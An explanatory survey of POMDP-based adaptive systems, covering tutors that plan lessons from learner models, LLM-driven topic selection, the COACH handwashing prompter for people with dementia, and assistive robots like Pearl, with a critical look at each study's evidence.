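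The second task was a number game, in which students had to identify a rule such as "multiples of seven" or "numbers between 64 and 83". In experiments with people, the POMDP tutors generally taught faster than tutors that chose activities at random. But no single learner model produced the best tutor on every task, so a designer can't assume that the most realistic-looking model will lead to the best teaching.

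Part of the gain may come from choosing informative examples, which doesn't require planning. Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, rebuilt the tutors and tested them on simulated students. On the letter task, their results mostly matched the original. But with the more capable types of simulated student, the planning tutors did no better than a simple tutor that always chose the activity with the greatest expected information gain. On the number game, the planning tutors beat the random ones but had no clear advantage over the simple tutor.

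The replication also found that the tutor assuming a continuous learner tended to overestimate what its students knew and didn't detect when its belief had become inaccurate. A tutor with this problem stops giving the quizzes that would correct its belief, because it calculates that they would waste time.

Human teachers seem to favour asking questions more than a POMDP planner does. *Ask or Tell*, published in 2020, reports two experiments in which participants helped to teach a student to build a tower of coloured blocks, and could either ask questions or give instructions. Compared with an algorithm that had solved the same task as a POMDP, they favoured questions even when asking cost them money. This is inefficient by the algorithm's standard, but the algorithm had an exact model of how its student learned, and a teacher who is less sure how a student learns has more reason to ask.

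### Making the model small enough to use

A concept-learning task covers one concept, while a practical course may cover dozens of skills. If each skill is either learned or not, twenty skills make 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million hidden states.

Folsom-Kovarik and colleagues reduced the number of states with a "state queue". The designer ranks the possible gaps in a student's knowledge by priority, and the tutor keeps a belief only about the first gap it has not yet dealt with. Until a gap reaches the front, the tutor uses the gap's original probability and ignores any evidence about it. Twenty gaps then need only 21 states, one for each gap and one for "finished". When several pieces of evidence arrive together, a second technique, the "observation chain", processes them one at a time.

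With these methods, their POMDPs could represent more than 100 features of a learner, and in simulations the compressed tutors taught as well as uncompressed ones. The benefit of compression depends on putting the learner's gaps in a good order of priority. If a student's answer to an early problem reveals a gap near the back of the queue, the tutor discards that information and has to find the gap again later.

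### Adding forgetting

Standard knowledge tracing assumes that students never forget a skill once they have learned it. That may be reasonable for an hour's lesson, but not for vocabulary they have to remember next week.

In 1972, the psychologist Richard Atkinson tested a system that taught German vocabulary using an estimate of what each student knew. His model treated each word as unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned, and a temporarily learned word could slip back to unlearned. The system always chose the word most likely to become permanently learned if taught next, without planning further ahead. Students taught this way did 108% better than students who saw words in random order. Students who chose their own words did 53% better, so their own judgement of what they knew was useful, but not as good as the model's estimates.

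Nioche, Murena and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Artificial Teachers by Considering How People Learn and Forget*, gave each student and each word a separate rate of forgetting. The chance of remembering a word is:

P(recall) = exp(−α · (1 − β)ⁿ⁻¹ · t)

Here t is the time since the student last saw the word, and n is how many times they have seen it. α is the initial rate of forgetting, and β determines how much each further showing slows it. If α is 0.5 per day and β is 0.4, a student who has seen the word once has a 61% chance of remembering it a day later. This rises to 74% after two showings, 84% after three and 94% after five.

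The system starts with a spread of possible values for α and β and narrows it after each answer. Nioche and colleagues paired this estimate with two kinds of teacher. The greedy teacher reviews a word whenever the chance of recall drops below 90%, and introduces a new word if nothing needs review. Before the planning teacher introduces a word, it uses the date of the final test to check whether the student has enough time left to learn that word and all the earlier ones.

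They compared both with the Leitner system, a common flashcard rule that lengthens the time until the next review after a right answer and shortens it after a wrong one. The planning teacher beat the Leitner system in all four simulated conditions.

The trial with people had a different result. Fifty-three volunteers learned the meanings of Japanese characters over a week, in two daily sessions of 100 questions. One session used the Leitner system and the other used either the greedy teacher (24 people) or the planning teacher (29 people). On the seventh day, the greedy teacher's students knew significantly more characters from those sessions than from the Leitner sessions, while the planning teacher's students showed no significant difference.

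Although the greedy teacher succeeded, it introduced many characters that its students never learned. The trial compared each teacher only with the Leitner system, so we can't conclude from it that the greedy teacher was better than the planning one.

Nioche and colleagues were surprised by the result and suspected that errors in the memory model build up when a system plans further ahead. Their simulations show some sign of the same problem. In the condition closest to the human trial, the teacher had to estimate a separate forgetting rate for every word. Every simulated student of the greedy teacher learned more than every student of the Leitner system, but the planning teacher's students learned more in only about 86% of such pairings, even though the simulated students forgot exactly as the formula predicts. So planning may suffer as soon as a system has to estimate the rates, and with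 people there are further errors because the formula only approximates how they forget.

One gap in the formula is that it treats five showings in ten minutes the same as five showings over a week, although psychologists have known since the nineteenth century that spacing out practice helps memory.

Leaving out forgetting can distort a tutor's choices. In a simulation presented in 2026, a tutor trained without forgetting reached mastery in about 25 steps instead of 37. It relied heavily on quizzes and used teaching and review less, since review has little benefit in a model where students don't forget.

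### Students who learn in different ways

Nioche and colleagues could fit a forgetting rate to each person because a flashcard session produces hundreds of answers. A student working through a maths course gives far fewer answers on each topic. *Inducing Individual Students' Learning Strategies through Homomorphic POMDPs* (Gao, Zeng and Pan, 2024) proposes a compromise in which the system sorts students into a few types and fits a separate POMDP to each type.

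The student types share skills, questions and an observation model, and differ only in the transition model, which describes how students learn. Gao and colleagues kept the observation model the same so that "mastered" would mean the same thing for everyone. If students who had mastered a topic got 80% of questions right in one type and 70% in another, the system would be using two different standards for mastery.

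The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each student is to belong to each type and using those estimates to refit the types. With limited data it can produce absurd results, such as a student who is more likely to answer correctly by guessing than by knowing the material. Gao and colleagues had to add rules to exclude such results.

When a new student arrives, the system has to estimate the student's type as well as their knowledge. Suppose the student in the fractions example is equally likely to be a fast learner, with a 30% chance of learning from each problem, or a slow one, with a 10% chance. If they get the first problem wrong and the second right, the probability that they are a fast learner rises only from 0.50 to 0.58. The system may therefore be well into a topic before it can identify the student's type.

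On records from two online learning systems, using three types instead of one improved predictions of whether students would answer the next question correctly, but only by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. Gao and colleagues then tested the resulting teaching plans on 10,000 simulated students, who answered ten questions each.

| Set of topics | Topics mastered, one type | Topics mastered, three types |
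|---|---|---|
| ASSIST1 (3 topics) | 2.14 | 2.53 |
| ASSIST2 (7 topics) | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| ASSIST3 (6 topics) | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| Quanlang1 (5 topics) | 3.21 | 4.02 |

The paper gives 2.83 for the three-type plan on ASSIST1, but its figures for the separate topics add up to 2.53, which also agrees with its significance test.

There were large differences behind the two ties. On ASSIST2, the share of students who mastered one topic fell from 73% to 34% under the three-type plan, while most of the other topics gained. A teacher might care a great deal about which topic declined. Gao and colleagues suggested that the plans lost their advantage on the more complicated sets because the larger belief state forced the planner to use rougher approximations. If so, using a better model of the student made the planning worse. No real students followed these plans, so the results don't show whether the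 gains would carry over to a classroom.

### What happened when people used these tutors

A 2019 review collected the roughly 40 controlled experiments that researchers had run by the end of 2018 to test, on people, teaching sequences that a computer had learned from data. Some of the systems used POMDPs and others used simpler models, but all fitted a model or policy to students' answers and then chose activities to maximise some measure of reward.

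In 21 of the studies, at least one learned sequence did significantly better than every alternative it was compared with. The effects were often large. Four more found a benefit only for weaker students, four had mixed results, ten found no difference and one found that the learned sequence did worse. (The review gives its total as 41 in one place and 36 in another, so the counts are approximate.)

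The results depended heavily on what the system was choosing:

| What the system chose | Result |
|---|---|
| Which word or fact to practise next | Better than the alternatives in 11 of 14 studies |
| Which examples of a single concept to show | Better than at least some alternatives in most studies |
| What type of activity to use on fixed material | Better in 4 of 10 studies, and for weaker students only in another 4 |
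| The order of topics that build on one another | No study beat every alternative |

The last row most resembles an ordinary school course. A student's grasp of one topic affects how they learn the next, so a model needs many more probabilities and much more data to fit them. Most of these studies also covered basic school mathematics, which the students were presumably learning in class at the same time. Only three of the 15 classroom studies found a clear overall benefit.

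The comparisons in the successful studies were often weak. About 71% of the studies that found a benefit compared the learned sequence only with a random one, or with another learned sequence that nobody had shown to work. Only 35% of the unsuccessful studies did so. A random order can be reasonable for flashcards, because it spaces out the reviews. But beating a random order doesn't show that a system would improve on a good textbook or an experienced teacher.

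In another trial, a social robot helped 28 fourth-grade pupils with long division over five sessions. It used a POMDP to estimate how well each pupil had mastered the material and how engaged they were, and to choose what kind of help to give. These pupils learned significantly more than pupils whose robot followed a fixed rule for giving help.

*Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* described an online course that learned which activities to assign without using a list of skills or any earlier data from the course. It compared favourably with two other ways of assigning work when the researchers considered learning, the number of assignments and dropout together. A system can therefore do well without an explicit estimate of each skill, at least on such a combined measure.

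### Does the benefit come from the estimate, the planning or the material?

The strongest evidence is for the value of the estimate, and it comes from vocabulary and other memory tasks. Several early systems used a model that ignored forgetting, and two studies that relied on it found no benefit. A 1969 experiment compared that model directly with a better model of memory. Only the tutor with the better model outperformed random order. Both tutors chose from the same items, so the material can't explain the difference.

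A model can be good without being fitted to data. In one study, a tutor that used a detailed psychological theory of memory, with parameters set by hand, beat one that used Atkinson's simpler model fitted to students' answers. This was the only study in which a learned sequence did worse than the alternative.

There is much less evidence that planning several steps ahead adds anything. Atkinson's system planned only one step ahead, as did the more successful of Nioche and colleagues' two automated teachers. Lindsey and colleagues also used a greedy rule in one of the better-controlled vocabulary studies, because simulations under two theories of memory had shown it to perform about as well as the best possible plan. Greedy choices work well here because the items are nearly independent and a review that helps now usually helps later.

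Planning should matter more when one topic depends on another, or when a quiz now would improve a decision several steps later. The learned sequences have done worst in the first case, probably because the models are least accurate there. In the second case, Rafferty and colleagues' tutors beat random teaching, but the replication suggests that a tutor that simply picks the most informative activity can do about as well.

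The role of the material is hardest to judge. In the studies of activity types, the systems mostly chose between worked examples and problems for the student to solve. Educational psychologists already knew that beginners gain more from worked examples and advanced students from solving problems. A fixed rule that started with examples and gradually introduced problems might have produced the same benefit, but most of these studies compared their systems with random choices instead.

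### Tutors built on language models

When a student asks a chatbot to explain a subject, the chatbot usually has no record of the student's earlier answers, and no course designer has listed the skills to teach. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (Tio, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) describes a tutor built for this situation. A language model breaks the student's question into up to 20 topics and draws a graph of how they depend on each other. For a question about tariffs and sanctions, the graph might include a path from international relations through diplomacy to tariffs and sanctions.

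A separate policy chooses the topic for each turn. The language model generates a Socratic-style question about that topic and assesses whether the student's reply shows understanding. The policy uses that assessment to choose the next topic.

Tio and colleagues described the choice of topics as a POMDP. The hidden state is which topics the student has mastered and how much successful practice they have had on the others. Each topic v has a hidden threshold k, the amount of practice that this student needs. After n turns on the topic, the chance of a good answer is:

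P(good answer) = min(n / k, 1) if the student has mastered every prerequisite, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of four, the chance rises from 25% after one turn to 100% after four. The tutor receives 10 points when the student masters the whole graph and loses 0.1 points for each turn before that, up to a limit of 100 turns.

The policy learned from simulated students who followed this formula, with different graphs, thresholds and amounts of prior knowledge in each session. It works from a summary of the student's record on each topic and the shape of the graph, without calculating a belief state. Tio and colleagues tested it with more simulated students on ten new subjects. In the tests that involved conversation, another language model turned each simulated result into a written reply.

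| Tutor | Sessions in which the student mastered every topic |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini or Gemini 3 Flash, told the hidden thresholds | 100% |
| Learned policy, given the student's results directly | 93% |
| Learned policy with TutorRL, a tutoring model | 82% |
| Learned policy with Qwen2.5, a general model | 78% |
| Fixed order, moving on after three good answers in a row | 42% |
| Random choice of topics | 28% |
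| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 3% |

The first and last rows suggest that the language models' main difficulty was working out what the student knew. When they had the true thresholds, they chose topics almost perfectly, and GPT-5-mini needed only about 3% more turns than the best possible tutor. Without the thresholds, the models did worse than random choice. They also got worse as the conversation went on. In the second half of a session, Gemini increasingly jumped to the final topic or gave replies that the software couldn't interpret as a choice.

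The fixed-order tutor failed for a different reason. It couldn't return to an earlier topic, so if it moved on too soon, the student couldn't make progress on anything that depended on that topic.

The comparison gave the learned policy an advantage. It was trained on thousands of simulated students who followed the same formula as the test students. Under that formula, nobody can answer a question correctly without knowing the prerequisites, though real students often can. The two language models had no such training, and both were small, fast versions rather than their makers' strongest models. Each was tested in only 30 sessions.

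All the students were simulated, and the simulation leaves out much of what a tutor does. A simulated student's progress depends on how many turns the tutor spends on a topic and whether the student already knows the prerequisites, so a clear explanation has the same effect as a confusing one. The results are therefore evidence about choosing topics and judging replies. Testing whether the conversations teach anything would require a trial with people.

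## How did the COACH system decide when to prompt people with dementia?

A person with dementia may know how to wash their hands but stop halfway because they lose track of which steps they have done. Usually a caregiver has to stand at the sink and remind them. COACH (Cognitive Orthosis for Assisting aCtivities in the Home) is a computer system that gives some of those reminders instead. Like a tutoring system, it has to estimate what someone knows from what they do, but a COACH user's grasp of the task can disappear and return within a minute.

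A group led by Alex Mihailidis in Toronto built three versions of COACH. The first combined neural networks with hand-written rules, and the second used an MDP, which assumed the user's state was known. The third used a POMDP, and the group tried it in 2007 with residents of a long-term care facility. *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, 2009) describes the model. *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports how the residents did.

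### What the camera showed and what the system had to infer

A camera above the sink tracked the user's hands and the towel by colour. It could show that a hand was at the soap, taps, water or towel, but the system had no sensor for running water and no microphone, so it had to infer whether the tap was on, whether the user had taken soap, and whether the user knew what to do next.

The model had nine state variables. Five of them described the task and the user:

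- The task step recorded whether the hands were dirty, soapy or clean, whether they were wet or dry, and whether the water was on. It had eight possible values.
- The behaviour was what the user was doing now: using the soap, at the water, at the taps, at the sink, drying, or away.
- The dementia level had three values, and the model assumed that it stayed the same for the whole trial.
- Awareness was whether the user knew what they were doing. It also had three values ("yes", "no" and "never") and could change at any moment.
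- Responsiveness was the kind of prompt, if any, that the user would respond to. It had four values, and could change from one day to the next but not within a session.

These five variables have 8 × 6 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 1,728 combinations. The other variables, which held information such as the system's last prompt, brought the total to 207,360 states.

The system chose from 25 actions. It could do nothing, call a caregiver, or give a prompt for one of the steps at one of three levels of detail. A minimal prompt was a short spoken instruction, such as to use the soap. A maximal prompt added the user's name and details such as where the soap was and the colour of the bottle. The most specific prompt added a video of someone carrying out the step.

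The system's main evidence was the position of the user's hands. It also recorded a "timeout" if the user's behaviour did not change for a long time, which suggested that they had lost track. Suppose the system estimates a 0.7 probability that the user is aware. If aware users pause that long 10% of the time and unaware users 60% of the time, the timeout lowers the probability to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18), or 0.28. The third kind of evidence came from a technician, who told the system which step the user had reached after a caregiver had helped.

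COACH interpreted the same movement differently depending on whether it had just given a prompt. If a user's hands went to the taps and came back without any prompt, the user had probably turned the water on. If they came back just after a prompt to use the soap, the user might have abandoned the tap to follow the instruction, so the model did not infer that the water was running.

The tracker produced 10 to 20 readings a second, but a spoken prompt takes a second or more. The system therefore waited for the hands to move and calculated what the new belief would be. It adopted the new belief and consulted its policy again only if the change in belief was large and lasted for a set number of frames. A timeout also triggered an update.

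One session with a woman known as S8 shows how these parts worked together. She turned on the water and rinsed her hands, but the system got only weak evidence that she had used the tap. When she began to dry her hands, it gave equal probability to the water being on and off. It also gave a fairly high probability to her not being fully aware of what she was doing, and after 31 seconds it gave the minimal prompt to use the soap. She didn't respond, so the belief shifted towards her needing a more specific prompt, and after a timeout the system played the video. She ignored that too, and the most probable state became that she was unaware and would not respond to any prompt. After about 70 seconds the system called the caregiver, who pointed at the soap, and S8 used it.

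The progression from a minimal prompt to a video to a caregiver resulted from the system's changing belief and the penalties in its reward function, not from a rule the designers wrote.

### What the reward function encouraged

The system received a large reward when the user finished washing. Every prompt carried a penalty, which was larger for more specific prompts because they could make people feel less independent. The penalty was also larger if the user was aware, or if the prompt came straight after another one. Calling a caregiver carried a large penalty if the user was aware or responsive.

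Hoey and colleagues described these rewards only in words, but Boger, Poupart and colleagues published numbers for their earlier POMDP for the same task in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (2005). The system gained 300 points when the user finished the task and 3 each time the user reached a new step. It lost 4, 5 or 7 points for each prompt, depending on the prompt's level.

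With those numbers, the penalty for prompting is very small. Ignoring discounting and the small rewards for each step, a minimal prompt is worth giving if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 4/300, or 1.3 percentage points. The most specific prompt needs a gain of only 2.3 points. A designer who considered a needless interruption a real harm would have to set a much larger penalty.

The best policy sometimes waited before prompting a user who had paused. If a user had not followed a prompt to dry their hands, Boger and colleagues' system repeated it after two time steps only if the user was probably responsive. It waited longer for someone who tended to be slow. An MDP version had no estimate of responsiveness and repeated the prompt to everyone.

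The researchers set the rewards by hand, drawing on earlier trials and conversations with caregivers. Boger and colleagues noted that data can supply the probabilities in a model but not the rewards. Caregivers find it hard to put a number on how undesirable a prompt is, but they can recognise good prompting, so Boger and colleagues proposed asking them to criticise the system's choices and adjusting the rewards to match.

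### Solving the model with Symbolic Perseus

A model of this size is far too large to solve exactly, so Hoey and colleagues used Symbolic Perseus, a point-based solver that Pascal Poupart had developed. In the voicemail example, each plan's value was a straight line over the belief in "delete". With 207,360 states, each plan instead has a list of 207,360 numbers, one for its value in each state. The plan's expected value is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by the belief in that state.

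The solver builds up a collection of good plans as follows:

1. It runs the model with a simple or random policy to collect a sample of beliefs that could actually arise.
2. It picks one of these beliefs at random. Using the plans from the previous round, it works out the best action at that belief and the best continuation after each possible observation. It adds the result to the new collection.
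3. It skips any belief whose value a new plan has already improved, and repeats step 2 for the rest. It then starts another round.

Skipping saves time because a plan that suits one belief often suits many similar ones. The standard Perseus algorithm does this too, but Symbolic Perseus stores the numbers differently. A full table of transition probabilities would need 207,360², or about 43 billion, entries for each action. Symbolic Perseus instead uses decision diagrams, which check one variable at a time and stop as soon as the remaining variables make no difference. For instance, the dementia level never changes in the COACH model, so the diagram can record that once instead of repeating it for every combination of step and behaviour.

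The solver also capped the collection at 150 plans, merged states with nearly equal values, and ignored very unlikely observations. It took 42 hours to complete 65 rounds. Once it had finished, the laptop that ran the trial only had to update the belief and look up the best action.

### Did planning beat a simple rule?

Before the trial, Hoey and colleagues compared the POMDP policy with simpler ones on simulated users. There were 36 types of user, with different combinations of dementia level, awareness and responsiveness. These averages give more weight to the types that the researchers expected to be more common:

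| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| POMDP | 4.8 |
| Hand-set thresholds on the belief | 4.6 |
| Act on the likeliest state | 2.9 |
| Never do anything | 0.5 |
| Always call the caregiver | −105 |
| Full knowledge of the user's state (upper bound) | 7.9 |

The POMDP performed best among the policies that could be used in practice, but it was not significantly better than the threshold rule or the most-likely-state policy. The threshold rule prompted when the user was probably unaware, at the level of detail the user was most likely to respond to, and called the caregiver if the user was unaware and unresponsive. This rule used the same belief state as the POMDP, so the small difference between them best measures what planning ahead added.

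The most-likely-state policy prompted sooner than the POMDP, so it scored higher with the most impaired, least responsive users (6.8 against 3.8). But it did badly with aware users, whom it interrupted too often. With the least impaired and most aware users, doing nothing scored 9.7 and the POMDP scored 8.3.

Boger and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for the POMDP with their earlier model, where it averaged 100.1 points, compared with 95.6 for the policy based on the most likely state. Both studies simulated users who behaved as the planner's model predicted, so we can't tell from either how the policies would compare when used with real people.

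Boger and colleagues also asked 30 professional caregivers to rate videos of an actor washing his hands. In some videos a caregiver with over 30 years' experience chose the prompts, and in others she read out prompts that the MDP version had chosen. The raters preferred the caregiver's own prompting on all five criteria. But the MDP got the higher score in 28 of 150 comparisons, and none of the raters suspected that a computer was involved.

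### The trial in Toronto

Eight residents joined the trial. One developed unrelated health problems, and another withdrew because her aggressive behaviour raised safety concerns. The other six had an average age of 86, and their substitute decision-makers had consented for them.

The trial lasted eight weeks, with one session each weekday, or 40 per person. A caregiver helped as usual for the first two weeks, and COACH gave the prompts for the next two. The researchers then repeated both phases. Participants sat in a wheelchair at the sink. In the COACH phases, the caregiver left the room and came back only if the system called her or she worried about the person's wellbeing.

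The five essential steps in a session were turning on the water, using soap, rinsing, turning off the water and drying. The table gives averages per session. The clinical score is from the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test on which lower scores mean greater impairment.

| Participant (average MMSE) | Steps done alone, without COACH | Steps done alone, with COACH | Caregiver interactions, without COACH | Caregiver interactions, with COACH |
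|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 (4) | 0.38 | 1.33 | 15.19 | 15.56 |
| S3 (15) | 4.95 | 5.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| S4 (12) | 4.10 | 5.00 | 1.95 | 0.00 |
| S5 (20) | 3.60 | 4.53 | 4.10 | 1.33 |
| S6 (13) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| S8 (11) | 4.57 | 5.00 | 2.05 | 1.94 |

S1 had severe dementia and the other five participants had moderate dementia. Mihailidis and colleagues reported that the moderate group completed 11% more steps alone when COACH was in use. Caregiver interactions fell by 66% according to the paper's tables and by 60% according to its abstract. The individual participants' results give about 60%.

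S4 and S5 account for more than 90% of that fall. S3 and S6 could already wash their hands almost without help, so they had little room to improve. The evidence for S4 and S5 is fairly good, because both improved when the researchers introduced COACH, got worse when they removed it, and improved again when they brought it back, which is hard to explain by practice alone.

S8 usually skipped the soap. COACH prompted her almost every time, and she often answered, "No thank you, I don't want to." She used the soap only when a human caregiver told her to, so she needed nearly as much help as before. This is hard to reconcile with the table, which lists her as completing all five steps alone in every COACH session. Mihailidis and colleagues counted her among four people who became independent, but only S3, S4 and S6 managed without the caregiver.

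S1 did more steps alone with COACH but needed as much human help as before. Her MMSE score fell from 5 to 3 during the trial. She completed a step after 5 of 33 correct prompts in the first COACH phase and after none of 40 in the second. Spoken and video prompts had stopped working for her, and she probably needed physical help with some steps.

### More than half the prompts were mistakes

Mihailidis and colleagues compared what COACH did at each point with what the user needed:

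| | COACH prompted | COACH did not prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The user had made an error | 147 | 18 |
| The user had not made an error | 152 | 433 |

They judged 77% of these outcomes correct (78% in the abstract), but in most of the correct ones the person didn't need a prompt and COACH didn't give one. COACH failed to respond to only 11% of errors, but it interrupted people too readily, and 152 of its 299 prompts were false alarms.

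Of the false alarms, 107 were prompts to use the soap, and 59 of those came after the user had finished all five steps, mostly while they were drying their hands. The tracking was accurate, and the system had correctly inferred that the user was done. After several seconds, however, its belief shifted back towards unwashed hands, and it started prompting again once that state became probable enough.

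The designers added this drift deliberately so that the system could recover if it wrongly concluded that someone had finished. For example, if a transition model gives a finished user a 5% chance of being back at the start at each update, and the hand positions provide little evidence either way, the probability that the user has finished falls from 1 to 0.60 after ten updates and below 0.5 after fourteen. A person who dries their hands slowly would then get a prompt to wash them again. For the next version, the group planned a cut-off that would end the prompts once the system was confident enough that the hands were clean and dry.

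False alarms could annoy participants or lead them to repeat steps. S6, who hardly needed the system, often asked what she had done wrong and then told it to shut up. Participants acted on 16 of the false alarms, for example by putting soap on clean hands. They then had to redo steps they had already done, which gave them more chances to get confused, and they usually needed the caregiver's help to finish. S5 was the most likely to respond to prompts, whether right or wrong, which helped him use COACH but also exposed him to its mistakes.

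COACH also gave some correct prompts too late. When users did the steps in the wrong order, it sometimes let them complete one or more wrong steps before correcting them.

### Did the prompts cause the improvement?

Participants ignored 253 of the 299 prompts. They completed a step in response to only 30 of the 147 correct prompts (20%), too few to explain the reported improvement. The gains in the table add up to 3.26 steps per session across the six participants, or about 65 steps if everyone completed 20 sessions with COACH. S1's gain comes to about 19 steps, but she followed a correct prompt only five times.

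One possible explanation is the caregiver's absence. Mihailidis and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes stopped for a few seconds and then carried on correctly, and that most human caregivers would not have waited that long. COACH did wait, so part of the benefit may have come from giving people more time, which doesn't require a POMDP. Comparing COACH with a caregiver who waited as long, or with a system that prompted after a fixed delay, would have helped to separate the effect of the extra time from that of the POMDP.

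COACH also had difficulty detecting whether its prompts had an effect. Later in the session with S8 described above, it prompted her to turn the water on and then off, each time just as she started the action. Hoey and colleagues couldn't tell whether she was responding to the prompts or would have acted anyway. The system treated both actions as responses, and the researchers remarked that it "may be giving itself too much credit".

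A mistake like this can affect later choices. If the system counts actions the user had already begun as responses to prompts, it will overestimate how responsive that person is and how useful prompts are. The model includes the chance that an aware user acts without help, which should limit the error. But the system updates its belief only about as often as it can speak a prompt, so it may not detect which came first when the prompt and the action start at nearly the same time.

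Hoey and colleagues also compared the reward the system expected, given its own beliefs, with the reward it earned according to a person who watched the videos. The averages were close, at 3.82 and 3.74, or nearly 80% of the simulated score, but the figures for individual users differed more. The system expected 1.84 with S1 and earned 0.51, while with S3 it expected 7.66 and earned 11.77. The averages were close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Only one person had rated each user's awareness.

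### Estimating a person's level of dementia

The system could carry its estimate of a user's dementia level from one session to the next, so that it could gradually identify a lasting trait. For the trial, Hoey and colleagues calculated these estimates afterwards from the recorded sessions. The estimates placed five participants in the most impaired of the three categories, each with a probability of at least 0.98, and participant S5 in the middle category with a probability of 0.98.

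S5, the only one of the six the system singled out, had the highest MMSE score, so the estimates agree with the clinical test to that extent. But they put S1, who scored 4, in the same category as S3, who scored 15. A random pick would also have had a one-in-six chance of finding the highest scorer. Hoey and colleagues claimed only that the results were consistent with a link between the two measures, and suggested adding a category for greater impairment.

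The researchers had described the estimate as a measure of how independently someone can wash their hands, not as a diagnosis. By that standard it did poorly. S3 and S6 washed their hands almost without help, yet the system placed them in the most impaired category. S5 needed more help than anyone else in the moderate group, yet the system rated him less impaired than either of them. A probability above 0.98 means that the evidence strongly favours one category if the model is right, but the model's assumptions about what the categories meant may have been wrong.

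Mihailidis and colleagues suggested that a future version of COACH might help detect changes in dementia by watching people over weeks or months. The University of Waterloo, where Hoey later worked, lists successors to COACH that also estimate the user's emotions, using a model called BayesAct.

### Building a new model in hours

COACH's model applied to one task, and adapting it to another meant specifying new states and probabilities by hand. *Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems* (Grześ, Hoey and colleagues, 2018) describes a faster method called SNAP (SyNdetic Assistance Process), in which a designer fills in a set of tables and software generates the model from them. The designer doesn't need to know how POMDPs work.

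The designer starts by watching videos of people doing the task. Each row of the main table links a situation to the behaviour that should come next and the mental ability it requires, such as recalling a step, recognising an object or seeing what it can be used for. For example, when the hands are dirty and the tap is off, the designer of one handwashing model gave the user a 65% chance of turning on the tap first and a 35% chance of taking soap first. SNAP then creates a prompt for each ability, and the designer enters how likely the user is to lose or regain that ability with and without the prompt.

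An engineer using SNAP took about six hours to model a factory task in which workers with developmental disabilities packed chocolates into a box. Grześ and colleagues compared this with an earlier handwashing model, which had taken more than six months. The comparison probably overstates the time SNAP saves, since the earlier team also had to work out what such a model should contain, but the saving is still large.

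Easy changes to a model can have unexpected effects. In a simulation of the new handwashing system, the system gave an unnecessary prompt when the probability that the user had finished was already 0.93. The expected value of prompting was 350.456, slightly higher than the 350.349 for doing nothing. Raising the penalty for that prompt from 0.5 to 0.55 stopped it. The designer noticed the problem because he knew what the system should do at that point. SNAP's software can find errors such as overlapping rows, but it does not formally check how the finished system will behave.

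SNAP also assumes that a user who doesn't take the expected step must lack an ability it requires. S8 understood the request to use soap and politely refused. A model with no state for refusal would treat her answer as a sign of impairment and might keep prompting her. The example tables also gave prompts an optimistic 95% chance of restoring a missing ability, whereas people in the COACH trial completed a step after only 20% of correct prompts. A person can regain an ability and still not complete the step, but the gap is wide enough to make the simulations look better than a trial would.

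Grześ and colleagues tested their models in simulation and, for handwashing, at a real sink with the designer playing a person with dementia. They hadn't yet tried the models with patients.

### Later versions of COACH

In a study published in 2013, the Toronto group left COACH running unsupervised in a dementia treatment facility, without adjusting it to each user. Its colour-based hand tracker worked badly. Czarnuch and Mihailidis (2014), in *Depth image hand tracking from an overhead perspective*, reported that it could not reliably tell a hand passing over the soap from one using it, and confused hands with bare arms or bald heads. It also failed on darker skin. In simulation, the system performed very well when given hand positions labelled by a person, which suggests that tracking limited its performance more than planning did.

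Czarnuch and Mihailidis replaced the tracker with one that used a depth camera. In tests with volunteers connected to the research team, the new system recognised 180 of the 192 steps that people completed, and only once recorded a step that had not happened. These volunteers did not have dementia, so the test provides little evidence about whether better tracking leads to better prompts for people who do.

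People also have to be willing to live with the cameras. *Speech-based prompting system to assist with activities of daily living*, by Murali Dharan, Alam and Mihailidis, describes a 2016 study of Rosetta, a home support system that gave reminders and monitored for emergencies. Its 42 users with dementia and their caregivers generally found it useful, but some refused to have the cameras installed, and the researchers repeatedly had to switch the system off because of technical faults.

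In 2021 Murali Dharan and colleagues tried a version of COACH without a camera. It kept the earlier planning software but asked users questions, such as whether the tap was on, and then asked them to confirm their answers. With ten healthy adults, it identified completed steps with 97.5% accuracy. It may be much less accurate with people with dementia, because it depends on their account of what they have just done. For a similar reason, the 2008 study had ruled out designs that needed explicit feedback from users.

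## How do assistive robots and wheelchairs infer what their user intends?

A robot that guides, carries or feeds someone has to work out what the person wants, often from unclear speech or unsteady joystick movements. Its wrong guesses can be harder to correct than those of an automated phone system, because the robot may already have led the person to the wrong room.

*Spoken Dialog Management for Robots* (Roy, Pineau and Thrun, 2000) treated the user's intention as the hidden state, whereas earlier systems had tracked their own state. At the same level of speech noise, the paper's POMDP made fewer mistakes than an MDP. It also adjusted its policy automatically as speech recognition got worse.

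### Pearl, a robot guide for older people

Pineau, Roy and Thrun later helped build Pearl, a mobile robot that reminded older people of appointments and accompanied them there. *Towards robotic assistants in nursing homes* (Pineau, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2003) describes Pearl's POMDP, whose 516 states covered where the robot and the person were, the person's status, where the robot should go, what it should remind the person about, and what the person had asked for.

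Exact solvers could not handle a model that large, so the group divided the actions into a hierarchy. One small POMDP chose a group of actions, and another chose an action within that group. They divided the actions rather than the states because a robot that can't observe its state can't determine which part of a divided state space it is in.

In a sample conversation, the robot Pearl gained 100 points for the right action, lost 1 for a clarifying question and lost 100 for an unsuitable action. With those numbers, if a question is sure to reveal what the user wants, Pearl should ask it unless it is already more than 99.5% certain of the answer. When the user wanted Pearl to go to the bedroom, the speech recogniser returned "that that hello be". Pearl asked the user to confirm the destination, and moved only after the recogniser had picked up "the bedroom".

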